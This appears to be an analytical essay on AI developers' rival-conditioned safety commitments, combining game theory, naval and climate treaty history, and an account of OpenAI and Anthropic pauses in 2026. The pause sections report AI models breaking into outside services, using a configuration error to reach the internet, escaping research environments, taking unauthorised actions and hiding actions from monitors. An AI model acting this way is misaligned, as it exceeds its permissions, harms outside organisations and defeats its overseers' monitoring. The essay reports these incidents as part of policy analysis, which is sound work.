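So far the rival's response has been a fixed number, but it may depend on what the developer has promised. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, can show how. In the games below, two developers each choose either to hold, meaning keep their safeguards, or to loosen them. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a developer, all things considered.

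| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both loosen | 1 each | 2 each |
| One loosens alone | 4 for the one that loosens, 0 for the other | 3 for the one that loosens, 0 for the other |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by loosening whatever the other does, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other holds and 1 instead of 0 if the other loosens. Both therefore loosen and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding. Many people in the industry see their situation this way. *Who Can Say No* (2026) says, "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others."

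An unconditional promise does badly in this game. If the developer will hold whatever happens, the rival gets 3 by holding and 4 by loosening, so it loosens, and the developer gets 0. If the developer instead promises to hold only while the rival holds, and the rival believes it, the rival gets 3 if both hold and 1 if both loosen, so it holds. The developer has accepted that holding alone is futile, but has given the rival a reason not to take its place. This is the best case for conditional promises, and here they answer the replacement argument.

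In a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, each side does best to cooperate if the other does. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, says to cooperate if doing so has the higher expected payoff, given how likely the other side is to cooperate. Suppose holding is worth 4 if the rival also holds and 0 if it loosens, while loosening is worth 3 if the rival holds and 2 if it loosens. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds, holding is worth 4*p* on average and loosening is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding has the higher expected payoff only if *p* is above 2/3.

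An unconditional promise works well in the stag hunt. A rival that is sure the developer will hold gets 4 by holding and 3 by loosening, so it will hold without being threatened. An exception can lead the rival to loosen, even though both companies would prefer that neither did. If the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the developer will use its exception, *p* falls to 0.6, and holding is then worth 2.4 to the rival and loosening 2.6.

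The effect of conditional promises also depends on where the developers start. Two developers that each promise "I will hold if you do" keep their promises whether both hold or both loosen. The promises help preserve strong safeguards if both developers start with them, but if both start with weak ones, each can wait forever for the other to strengthen its own. GovAI's observation that Anthropic moved from a strong default to a weaker one in 2026 is therefore important.

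### Which game developers are playing

The two games differ mainly in whether a developer that loosens alone does better than if both had held. That depends on how much it gains by getting ahead and how much of the danger it bears.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can finish sooner by skimping on safety. Adding teams can raise the danger, and so can greater enmity between them (how much each team minds another winning), especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Believing that a less responsible developer would otherwise control the technology is a form of this enmity. It makes losing more frightening, so a developer that acts on the belief has more reason to cut corners, and its rivals feel the same way about that developer.

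*Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that countries racing to AGI are in a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and ignore how much racing causes opponents to race. In the formula, *r* may be high partly because the developer is going ahead.

Models also differ on who suffers from a disaster. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer that ignored safety, which lowers the payoff from loosening alone and makes the game more like a stag hunt. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a disaster ends both firms' profits, even if only one was careless. Real developers face both kinds of risk, since a scandal mostly hurts the company that caused it and a catastrophe would hurt everyone.

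*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can either pace themselves to match the steady advance of safety research or race ahead of it. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms earn more by racing, and they race. At middling risk, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt. When the risk is high, only pacing is stable. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the top speed of development. Risk is then low at constant disaster rates below 0.5, middling between 0.5 and 1, and high above 1.

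In the model's main analysis, a threat to race forever after any breach can keep both firms at the slower pace only if each would earn more that way than by racing. A conditional promise can therefore keep firms out of a race that both want to avoid, but it can't make them want to avoid it. The firms in the model also count only their own profits, so they might race at a level of risk where losses to the public would justify slowing down.

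People in experiments also respond to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Choosing the unsafe option carried a risk to themselves that could build up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe play, so attitudes to risk alone do not explain it. Playing for small stakes in a laboratory is very different from running a company, but the result suggests that a race is easier to prevent at the start than to calm later.

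### Late discoveries and false alarms

A conditional promise deters a rival only if the developer is likely enough to notice when the rival loosens. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma, the developer detects loosening with probability *d* and responds at once. The rival's expected payoff from loosening is then 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. This is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint when *d* is above one third, so on these payoffs even fairly poor detection is enough.

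Slow detection can also make loosening worthwhile for a rival. Suppose the game repeats every month, and each developer values next month's payoff at 90% of this month's. A rival that loosens gains 1 a month until the other developer notices, then loses 2 every month after that. The rival ends up worse off if the other developer notices within ten months, but better off if detection takes eleven.

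*Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches a similar result for companies that hide new models until release. At moderate risk, the firms can sustain pacing only if the gap between building a model and releasing it is short enough, because a firm that cheats keeps the lead it built up in secret. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help rivals find out sooner. *Who Can Say No* describes how states have gone further, with the American and Soviet governments opening their missile sites to each other's inspectors in 1987.

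In *Racing to the precipice*, however, the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's abilities. Unlike the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, these teams choose their safety level once and can't react to cheating, so learning that the race is close only tempts them to take risks. For clauses about rivals, this suggests that companies should share evidence about safeguards more readily than evidence about who is ahead, though a clause that depends on a company's lead unfortunately requires the latter.

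Developers will also sometimes misjudge their rivals. Suppose two developers each have a one-way clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards if the other is careless and doesn't require it to restore them afterwards. Each checks on the other ten times, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly finding the rival careless. The chance that neither developer makes this mistake is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. If one does, it lowers its safeguards, and the other then has a genuine reason to lower its own. If only one developer had such a clause, the chance of no mistake would be 60%.

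Requiring a second, independent check before acting would cut the chance of wrongly judging the rival careless to 0.25%, and the two clauses would then survive with a probability of 95%. The developer would also miss more real cases. If one check detects a careless rival 80% of the time, two checks would both detect it 64% of the time, which is still far above the one third that deterrence requires. A second check by the same staff, with the same interest in the answer, would not be independent, so most of the benefit depends on using outsiders.

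Askell and colleagues also pointed out that trust can spiral down after a single misunderstanding, so they thought a degree of forgiveness could be valuable. The 2024 and 2025 clauses from Anthropic and OpenAI make no such allowance, such as a waiting period in which the rival could correct the problem or dispute the finding.

### Bigger battleships, 1936–1938

Governments have tried both limits that loosen if rivals exceed them and limits that tighten if rivals match them. The best-known example of the first kind was a naval treaty.

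In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Japan had walked out of the negotiations that January, so the signatories made provisions for countries that stayed outside. The gun limit would go back to 16 inches if others did not accept 14-inch guns, which is what happened (Naval Gazing, 2019). Under the "escalator" clauses, the signatories could also exceed the treaty's limits if a non-signatory laid down ships that breached them.

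The gun provision was simple to apply, because a country either accepts a limit or doesn't. Applying the escalator clause to tonnage was harder, because it required evidence about ships under construction. According to Warship Projects' *Profile No.GB002* (2019), by February 1938 Britain expected to use the clause soon because Japan would not answer questions about the size of its new battleships. Navy General Board, a naval history site, describes the clause as a hedge by governments that lacked the solid evidence needed to accuse anyone of a breach.

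The three signatories did not at first agree on how to respond. Papers Past's *Bigger Battleships* reported that all three had decided in March to build ships of 42,500 tons, but about a week later Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reported that France would stay within the limit unless another European power broke it. On 30 June, after three months of talks, they signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches, according to the First Lord of the Admiralty in Hansard (1938). Britain and the Soviet Union signed a matching protocol in July, according to Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938), and UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938) records that Italy joined in December.

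The suspicion was correct. Japan had laid down the battleship *Yamato*, which displaced more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. If the clause had required anything like OpenAI's "rigorous" confirmation, the signatories could hardly have used it against the largest breach of the period. But they relied on Japan's silence, and silence is weak evidence. A developer that says nothing about its safeguards may be hiding poor ones or just protecting trade secrets.

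The clause failed as a threat to Japan, which had not signed the treaty and had started building before anyone invoked the clause. According to the same April report, Japanese naval circles even said that the American decision would compel Japan to build bigger ships, which gave their navy a public excuse for what it was already doing. The clause worked better as an orderly way to loosen the limit. The signatories consulted each other, acted together and replaced the limit with one 29% higher, when they could have dropped limits altogether. No AI developer's relaxation clause requires the developer to agree on a new common limit with anyone. War broke out fourteen months after the protocol, so there was little time to see whether the new limit would last.

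### Europe's offer of 30%, 2007–2011

In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. It promised a 30% cut if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. European Commission (2009) called the 20% cut "autonomous", and the EU wrote that cut into law at the end of 2008, according to EUbusiness.

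Terra Daily's *EU cools rhetoric on deeper unilateral emissions cuts* reported that the other large industrial powers did not respond with comparable offers at the Copenhagen climate talks in December 2009. According to EUobserver, the EU then decided neither to cut emissions by 30% alone nor to withdraw its conditional offer to do so. In Eco-Business' *EU 30 pct CO2 cut still on offer for climate talks*, the EU's chief negotiator said in November 2011 that the offer still stood and that relaxing its conditions was "politically not on the cards". The EU never adopted the 30% target for 2020.

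The word "comparable" caused some of the difficulty. European Union (2011), a presentation to the United Nations, calculated that developed countries' pledges added up to cuts of 13–18%, short of the 25–40% needed, and acknowledged that comparability depended on several criteria. Other countries could make the same complaint about the EU. CAN Europe (2009), a network of climate campaign groups, cited a study in which an equal effort would have required the EU to cut by 35%.

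The offer was also a weak incentive for other countries. The campaigners cited research from the Potsdam Institute that the EU would benefit from a 30% cut even if other countries delayed. If so, the EU's threat to stay at 20% was a threat to hurt itself. But Poland, Italy, Cyprus and Malta had opposed the conditional offer because they feared the cost to industry, according to *EU agrees to make lowest climate offer to UN*. A foreign government could reasonably doubt either that the EU would stay at 20% or that it would manage to go further.

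The EU's offer of a further cut persuaded nobody, but its failure did little harm because the 20% cut did not depend on it. Once its trigger was met, a naval power could build bigger ships, whereas the EU would at worst be left with the cut it had already promised. A condition is therefore much safer on an extra promise than on the original one.

### Relaxation clauses

A relaxation clause has the right form to deter a rival in a prisoner's dilemma, since the developer keeps its safeguards until another developer loosens its own. But companies have not used these clauses as threats. OpenAI and Anthropic both justified theirs by saying that their own safeguards would matter less once a rival was careless, which is a concession to the replacement argument.

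The limits that make OpenAI's clause safer for the public also weaken it as a threat. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, and any change it makes must not meaningfully raise the overall risk. A careless rival therefore knows it will keep some of its advantage, because OpenAI will not fully match its conduct. Removing the limits would strengthen the threat but make the clause more dangerous. It would also do nothing about a developer that has already dropped its safeguards, just as the naval clause came too late to influence Japan.

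A rival-conditioned clause is more likely to apply when a developer has more rivals. Suppose a developer has five competitors, and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous, poorly protected model in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The developer's safeguards depend on the least careful of the five, even if the other four are as careful as the developer.

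The comparisons that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make inside their assessments concede the replacement argument without answering it. Competitors cannot see these comparisons happen, so the comparisons do not threaten them or give them a reason to behave better. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that Meta measures risk relative to existing capabilities. Such a baseline can rise a long way over time. If each of ten successive releases adds only 10% to the dangerous help already available, the total after the tenth is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 times the original level.

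### The promise to stop and assist

OpenAI's Charter changes the race by removing a competitor. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three labs put 50% of their computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. With two labs, the share of computing power falls to 11% and the chance of catastrophe to 53%. The calculation holds constant how dangerous the industry is at any given pace, so the chance falls because each lab has fewer rivals to fear.

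The benefit of one lab withdrawing is much smaller in a crowded field. In the calculation, the chance of catastrophe is 81% with either four or five labs, because all of them race as fast as they can. Going from four labs to three lowers it by six percentage points. These numbers are not forecasts, because the calculation assumes a pessimistic scenario. The pattern still supports the earlier objection that OpenAI's withdrawal would help less if several other labs were close behind.

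The calculation covers stopping competition but not assisting a competitor, which is legally riskier. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) suggests that a court might treat a promise only to stop competing as a unilateral decision. A promise to help a particular competitor looks more like an agreement between rivals, which antitrust law examines closely.

For careful rivals, the promise answers the replacement argument by making replacement the aim, but for careless ones it gives no answer.

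### Matching clauses and lead conditions

Like the EU's offer, Anthropic's matching clause adds a conditional promise to plans that Anthropic says it will carry out anyway, so those plans remain if the condition fails. The weakness of both is that many others have to act first. If each of five competitors independently has an 80% chance of being able to show that its safeguards are strong, the chance that all five can is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

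The commitment to copy one competitor's better safeguard avoids this problem, and in principle it rewards a company for going first. In the monthly prisoner's dilemma above, suppose both developers start with weak safeguards. A rival that tightens first gets 0 a month until the other developer matches it and 3 a month afterwards. If neither tightens, it gets 1 a month. The rival gains by going first if the other developer matches it within ten months. But Anthropic promises only a significant effort, with no deadline, so a competitor can't count on being matched that soon.

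The lead condition applies when restraint is easiest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a model of two countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, the frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. Pausing can also slow rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if one of three labs cuts its capabilities research almost to zero, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what a rule binding all three labs would achieve.

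The difficulty comes when the lead runs out. The pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* begins much like Anthropic's clause, since the leader may slow down while the follower catches up. Once they are level, both firms keep to the pace of safety research, which makes the leader's initial slowdown worthwhile. Against a rival that never slows down, the leader gains only a short period of safety and gives up its lead. In one example, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it keeps to the pace of safety research until the rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start.

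Anthropic's duty to delay ends exactly where the second stage should begin. Its matching clause could supply that stage, but one careless competitor releases Anthropic from it, and the replacement argument then prevails by default. Anthropic can reply that holding back against such a rival would achieve little. That may be true of attackers who look for the weakest model, but it is largely false of accidents. Accidents matter here because both duties take effect at the threshold for automated AI research, where loss of control is one of the main dangers.

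*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* discusses a proposal that would reverse the usual condition, so that a rival's failure led to more restraint instead of less. Developers would each sign an agreement with the same outside auditor, which would test all their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If any model failed, all the developers would pause certain research and development. The auditor, rather than a competing developer, would decide whether a pause was required. Companies that signed could not gain ground on one another by being careless, which would remove the temptation that creates a prisoner's dilemma between them.

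Under this arrangement, a lab far behind the others would lose little by failing a test and might welcome the chance to stop the leaders, so the auditor would need some way to exclude it. Antitrust authorities might also see a pause by all the major developers as an agreement to restrict output. According to the paper, an independent auditor and objective tests could help the companies defend the pause, and a pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

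## Developers that held back while rivals went on, July–December 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training or delayed a release while other developers carried on. These cases are a partial test of the replacement argument with real companies, whereas game theory and old treaties can only suggest how AI developers will respond when a competitor holds back. In their public explanations, neither company cited a rival-conditioned clause or made its pause depend on a competitor joining in.

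| Developer and date | What stopped | What went on | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, for longer | Smaller training runs, evaluations, customer products | The break-in at Hugging Face; signs that Astra was dangerous in cybersecurity |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | Products already on sale | A research model's unauthorised internet access |
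| OpenAI, October | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sale of earlier models | The model's behaviour in internal tests |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier training of unreleased models, for several weeks; work on new product features | Sale of existing models | Two incidents during cybersecurity tests |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model, for at least six weeks; general release of new frontier models | Research, existing products | A higher standard of security, alignment and misuse detection |

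### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had stopped this training for two weeks on models intended for release while it secured its research systems. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, it had also halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it restart. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, as it later wrote in *Path to Astra*.

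OpenAI's stated reasons all concerned its own systems. Its models had broken into Hugging Face and four other services, and it suspected that Astra had reached Critical capability in cybersecurity, the level at which its framework requires safeguards even during development. OpenAI was therefore partly doing what its policy required, which makes August the period's clearest case of a developer keeping an if-then commitment despite competition. However, a company whose models had just attacked outsiders would probably have stopped to make repairs anyway.

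OpenAI's leaders thought other developers were building such models too. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki spoke of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". This is close to premise 1 of the replacement argument, that another developer will do the same thing at about the same time. Pachocki said the outside development made the work urgent, but OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for another ten days.

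The September pause was shorter but covered more. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It restarted on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Some reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

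The pause had some value regardless of what rivals did, because OpenAI would have needed to fix those flaws anyway. But it did not find them all. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

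At the end of September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The replacement argument is weak in this case because a rival that releases another strong model may take the customers OpenAI would have had, but doesn't recreate the particular flaw that OpenAI kept off the market.

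### Anthropic's summer pause and November delay

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic became the second leading developer to disclose a pause. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic had removed the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests involved.

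Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Resuming therefore depended on something Anthropic could control, whereas under a rival-conditioned clause it would have depended on a competitor's conduct.

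The announcement of 30 November is more useful as a test, because Anthropic said no incident had prompted it. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better security and alignment for its next generation of models than it then had. It therefore postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. He said he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory.

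Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. It began an experiment in which, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company had reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others.

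Anthropic's February policy contains two duties to delay, one of which applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead. Amodei invoked neither. He wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic had such a lead. The delay was discretionary, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

The halt on general releases is the most surprising of these steps because misuse classifiers protect against deliberate attacks, where the replacement argument is strongest. Anthropic held back its models even though it could have argued, as it did in its 2024 footnote, that doing so for this reason would achieve little.

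Anthropic had also held back for longer earlier in the year. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Amodei said in October that the company had kept Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

### How much time the delay bought

The six-week pretraining delay is nearly half of a three-month lead, and Amodei called it "very substantial", but it may postpone dangerous capabilities very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had modelled the effect. Its median estimate was a postponement of only two or three days, though the group thought its model underestimated this a little.

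That is 5–7% of the 42 days. The figure is small in the model because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods and use the spare computing power for other work, so the later run may begin from a better position. If Lifland's estimate is about right, Anthropic lost less ground to its rivals than 42 days would suggest, but also removed less risk.

The group expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect. It estimated that if Anthropic kept to the wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the median delay would be about two weeks for fully automating AI research and about four weeks for automating nearly all white-collar work. Lifland stressed that such estimates are very uncertain.

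A waiting period lengthens each round in which one model helps to build the next. If a round takes 60 days, a 14-day wait extends it to 74 days and slows progress by 19%. If better models later cut the round to 14 days, the same wait doubles it to 28 days and halves the pace, so the rule has more effect as automation speeds up. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The real slowdown would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

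### What rivals did next

Competitors kept releasing models while other developers held back. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause.

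These releases are weak evidence of replacement. A model that comes out within weeks of a rival's pause was largely built before the pause began, so its developer would probably have released it anyway. Showing that a rival had replaced Anthropic's delayed training run would require knowing whether Google or OpenAI had started a similar run in the same weeks, and neither company publishes such dates. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its stock-market filing on 26 October, so rivals had five weeks' notice before Amodei's essay. None appears to have said that it sped up or slowed down in response.

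The companies that paused did not visibly stop competing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber in November, after both its pauses, and Anthropic released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November. But customer usage would be a poor early measure of how much Anthropic's delay hurt its business, because a postponed training run can affect sales only once the model would have been on the market. A company's share of usage on any one day also depends on which companies have just released products.

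Anthropic's share price has the same weakness. The shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the essay, Nolan reported, which might mean that investors did not mind the delay, but they could have read about it in October. Tech Trenches also points out that the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy. Scripps News reported that the company's value had fallen 35%, from $2 trillion to around $1.3 trillion, in the eleven days since the shares began trading, so a 7% rise is hard to interpret.

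### Other reasons to hold back

OpenAI and Anthropic had reasons to stop in the summer that would have applied even without competitors. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and carrying on unchanged would have invited lawsuits and regulation. Better security against theft also protects a company's most valuable asset, its model weights, so a developer can invest in it and still accept the replacement argument.

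Anthropic had another reason to announce a delay in November, because doing so was one way to answer its critics. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that the company was not a safe AI lab.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's slowdowns also overlapped, so each company held back while a major rival was slowing too. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn as Anthropic was giving up. The same reader guessed that Chinese developers had fallen behind because it had become harder to train their models on the outputs of American ones. If so, holding back put both companies at less of a competitive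 disadvantage than it usually would, although Google was close behind and releasing models quickly.

Outsiders can't confirm that the November delay took place. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. Another LessWrong commenter wondered whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks refining those models anyway. The prospectus makes a false claim somewhat less likely, because a company that misleads investors risks legal action, and even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something.

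### Amodei's essays, and what Anthropic will do alone

Anthropic's first proposal for slowing down depended on its rivals. In June 2026 it floated a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. All the leading labs would have to take part and show credibly that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that it was a genuine call to slow down. Tech Trenches called it a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse.

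In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI companies would embed outside expert evaluators with about the same access as employees. Democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on exports of AI technology. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own, but no company could take the other two alone.

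In his second essay, Amodei turned the middle step into an outline for federal legislation. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they began training it or using it internally, submit it to independent tests, and admit embedded evaluators. Congress would also require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model could help to improve its successors, and a qualified agency could extend it. Anthropic's own trial period is 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter of that. The company is in effect prepared to do a small part alone and the rest only when a law binds its competitors, although Amodei did not say whether it would wait 60 days if they did.

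Unlike the June proposal, the smaller promise constrains Anthropic even when a rival refuses to cooperate. But Anthropic gives up little by making it, and wrote the exemptions itself. It is often difficult to tell whether a project improves a model's safety or its abilities, and Anthropic will make that judgement.

Amodei described two ways for the government to slow development more broadly. It could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training and release of models that reach certain abilities without matching safeguards. He prefers the second because a company could then move faster by building better safeguards. Lifland prefers limits on computing power, which inspectors can measure without deciding whether a model is safe. Scientists cannot yet determine how dangerous a given model is, and he thinks officials deciding case by case could not avoid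 contested judgements.

A law that slows all American developers leaves only foreign ones to take their place. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. A slowdown longer than that lead would therefore need either China's agreement or controls that kept China from catching up.

### Evaluators, a letter and an accord

Altman responded to the first essay within days. He agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on embedded evaluators, the Indian news agency ANI reported in September. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a rival answering restraint with restraint, and it is evidence against the assumption that competitors' conduct is fixed. It would be stronger evidence if the commitment demanded more, since admitting a few evaluators is a much smaller concession than slowing a training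 run.

Anthropic has since brought in METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Mowshowitz called the commitment excellent but thinks the companies have not kept all of it. He says they want to protect their intellectual property and find full access expensive and annoying to provide, so the evaluators have less access than employees. If each company uses the other's arrangements as its standard, both could stay at this weaker level of access.

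The word "pacing" had spread through the industry before Amodei's first essay. At the start of September, Axios reported that the frontier companies had joined forces to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from people working in the industry. Axios considered "pacing" a milder term than "stopping". Signing lets employees show their managers and competitors that they would support a joint slowdown, which might make each company less afraid of moving first. The letter doesn't oblige any company to slow down, whatever its rivals do.

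At the end of the month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Because all six accepted the same duties at once, none had to fear that the others would gain by refusing. But nobody can enforce the accord in court, and it does not limit the pace of training or the release of models. It does help outsiders learn what a company is doing, which the conditional promises in the prisoner's dilemma depended on. In November Amodei went further and asked Congress to require such measures.

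### OpenAI's call for shared thresholds

OpenAI published its proposal for common thresholds, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far the most capable AI systems may surpass people. The limits could rise as safeguards improved and people became more capable. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), they wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called on other leading developers to say the same.

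They suggested that the first threshold should concern whether a developer can reliably monitor what its model is doing. Companies would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests to decide when a model has reached a threshold. A model that gives the correct next piece an average probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Lower perplexity usually means a more capable model.

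Perplexity is a reasonable basis for comparing rivals, since developers can measure it on the same text without having to agree on what counts as dangerous. But reinforcement learning after pretraining can add abilities without lowering perplexity, so two models with the same score may pose quite different risks. A company could also improve its score by training on the test passages, unless an outside body kept them secret.

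OpenAI's proposal depends more explicitly on what rivals do than Anthropic's November measures do. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, and it did not promise to stop at the first threshold if its rivals refused to. In 2025 it had reserved the right to lower its safeguards after a rival's careless release. It now proposed to prevent such releases by having every company wait at the same points.

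The proposal also differs from the Charter, in which OpenAI promised to stop competing with the leader and help it. Under shared thresholds, all the companies would keep competing below a common limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

### Objections to pacing

People who reject slowing down think a legal limit on the pace of AI development would be worse than the race. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, called Amodei's plan "Skynet with a press office", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. He argued that the regulator would become a single point of failure, because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thought that rules written for companies with large legal teams would let incumbents shut out newcomers.

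Le Pogam's first point is fair but overstated. Amodei did propose that the power to block models should follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", though a procedure does not guarantee good judgement. Whether Le Pogam's second point holds depends on the rule. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would hold back the leaders and leave a small company alone until it caught up. Mandatory audits would do more to favour companies that can easily afford them.

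Freedom Bunker, which reposted the criticism, applied the replacement argument to countries, adding sarcastically that China would surely adopt a speed limit too. Lifland shares the worry about China but concludes that an agreement with it is probably necessary, because he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than any American lead. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show that it was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland's plan also depends on what the rival does, but it starts with restraint and loosens only if the rival refuses, the reverse of Anthropic's February policy.

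A LessWrong commenter defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone with a rough calculation. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping alone looks like a bad bet. But these figures make the rival twice as dangerous, so the break-even point is again where rivals replace half the withheld work. The commenter assumed they would replace all of it. That may be true of a permanent withdrawal, but the argument is much less convincing against a delay of a few months.

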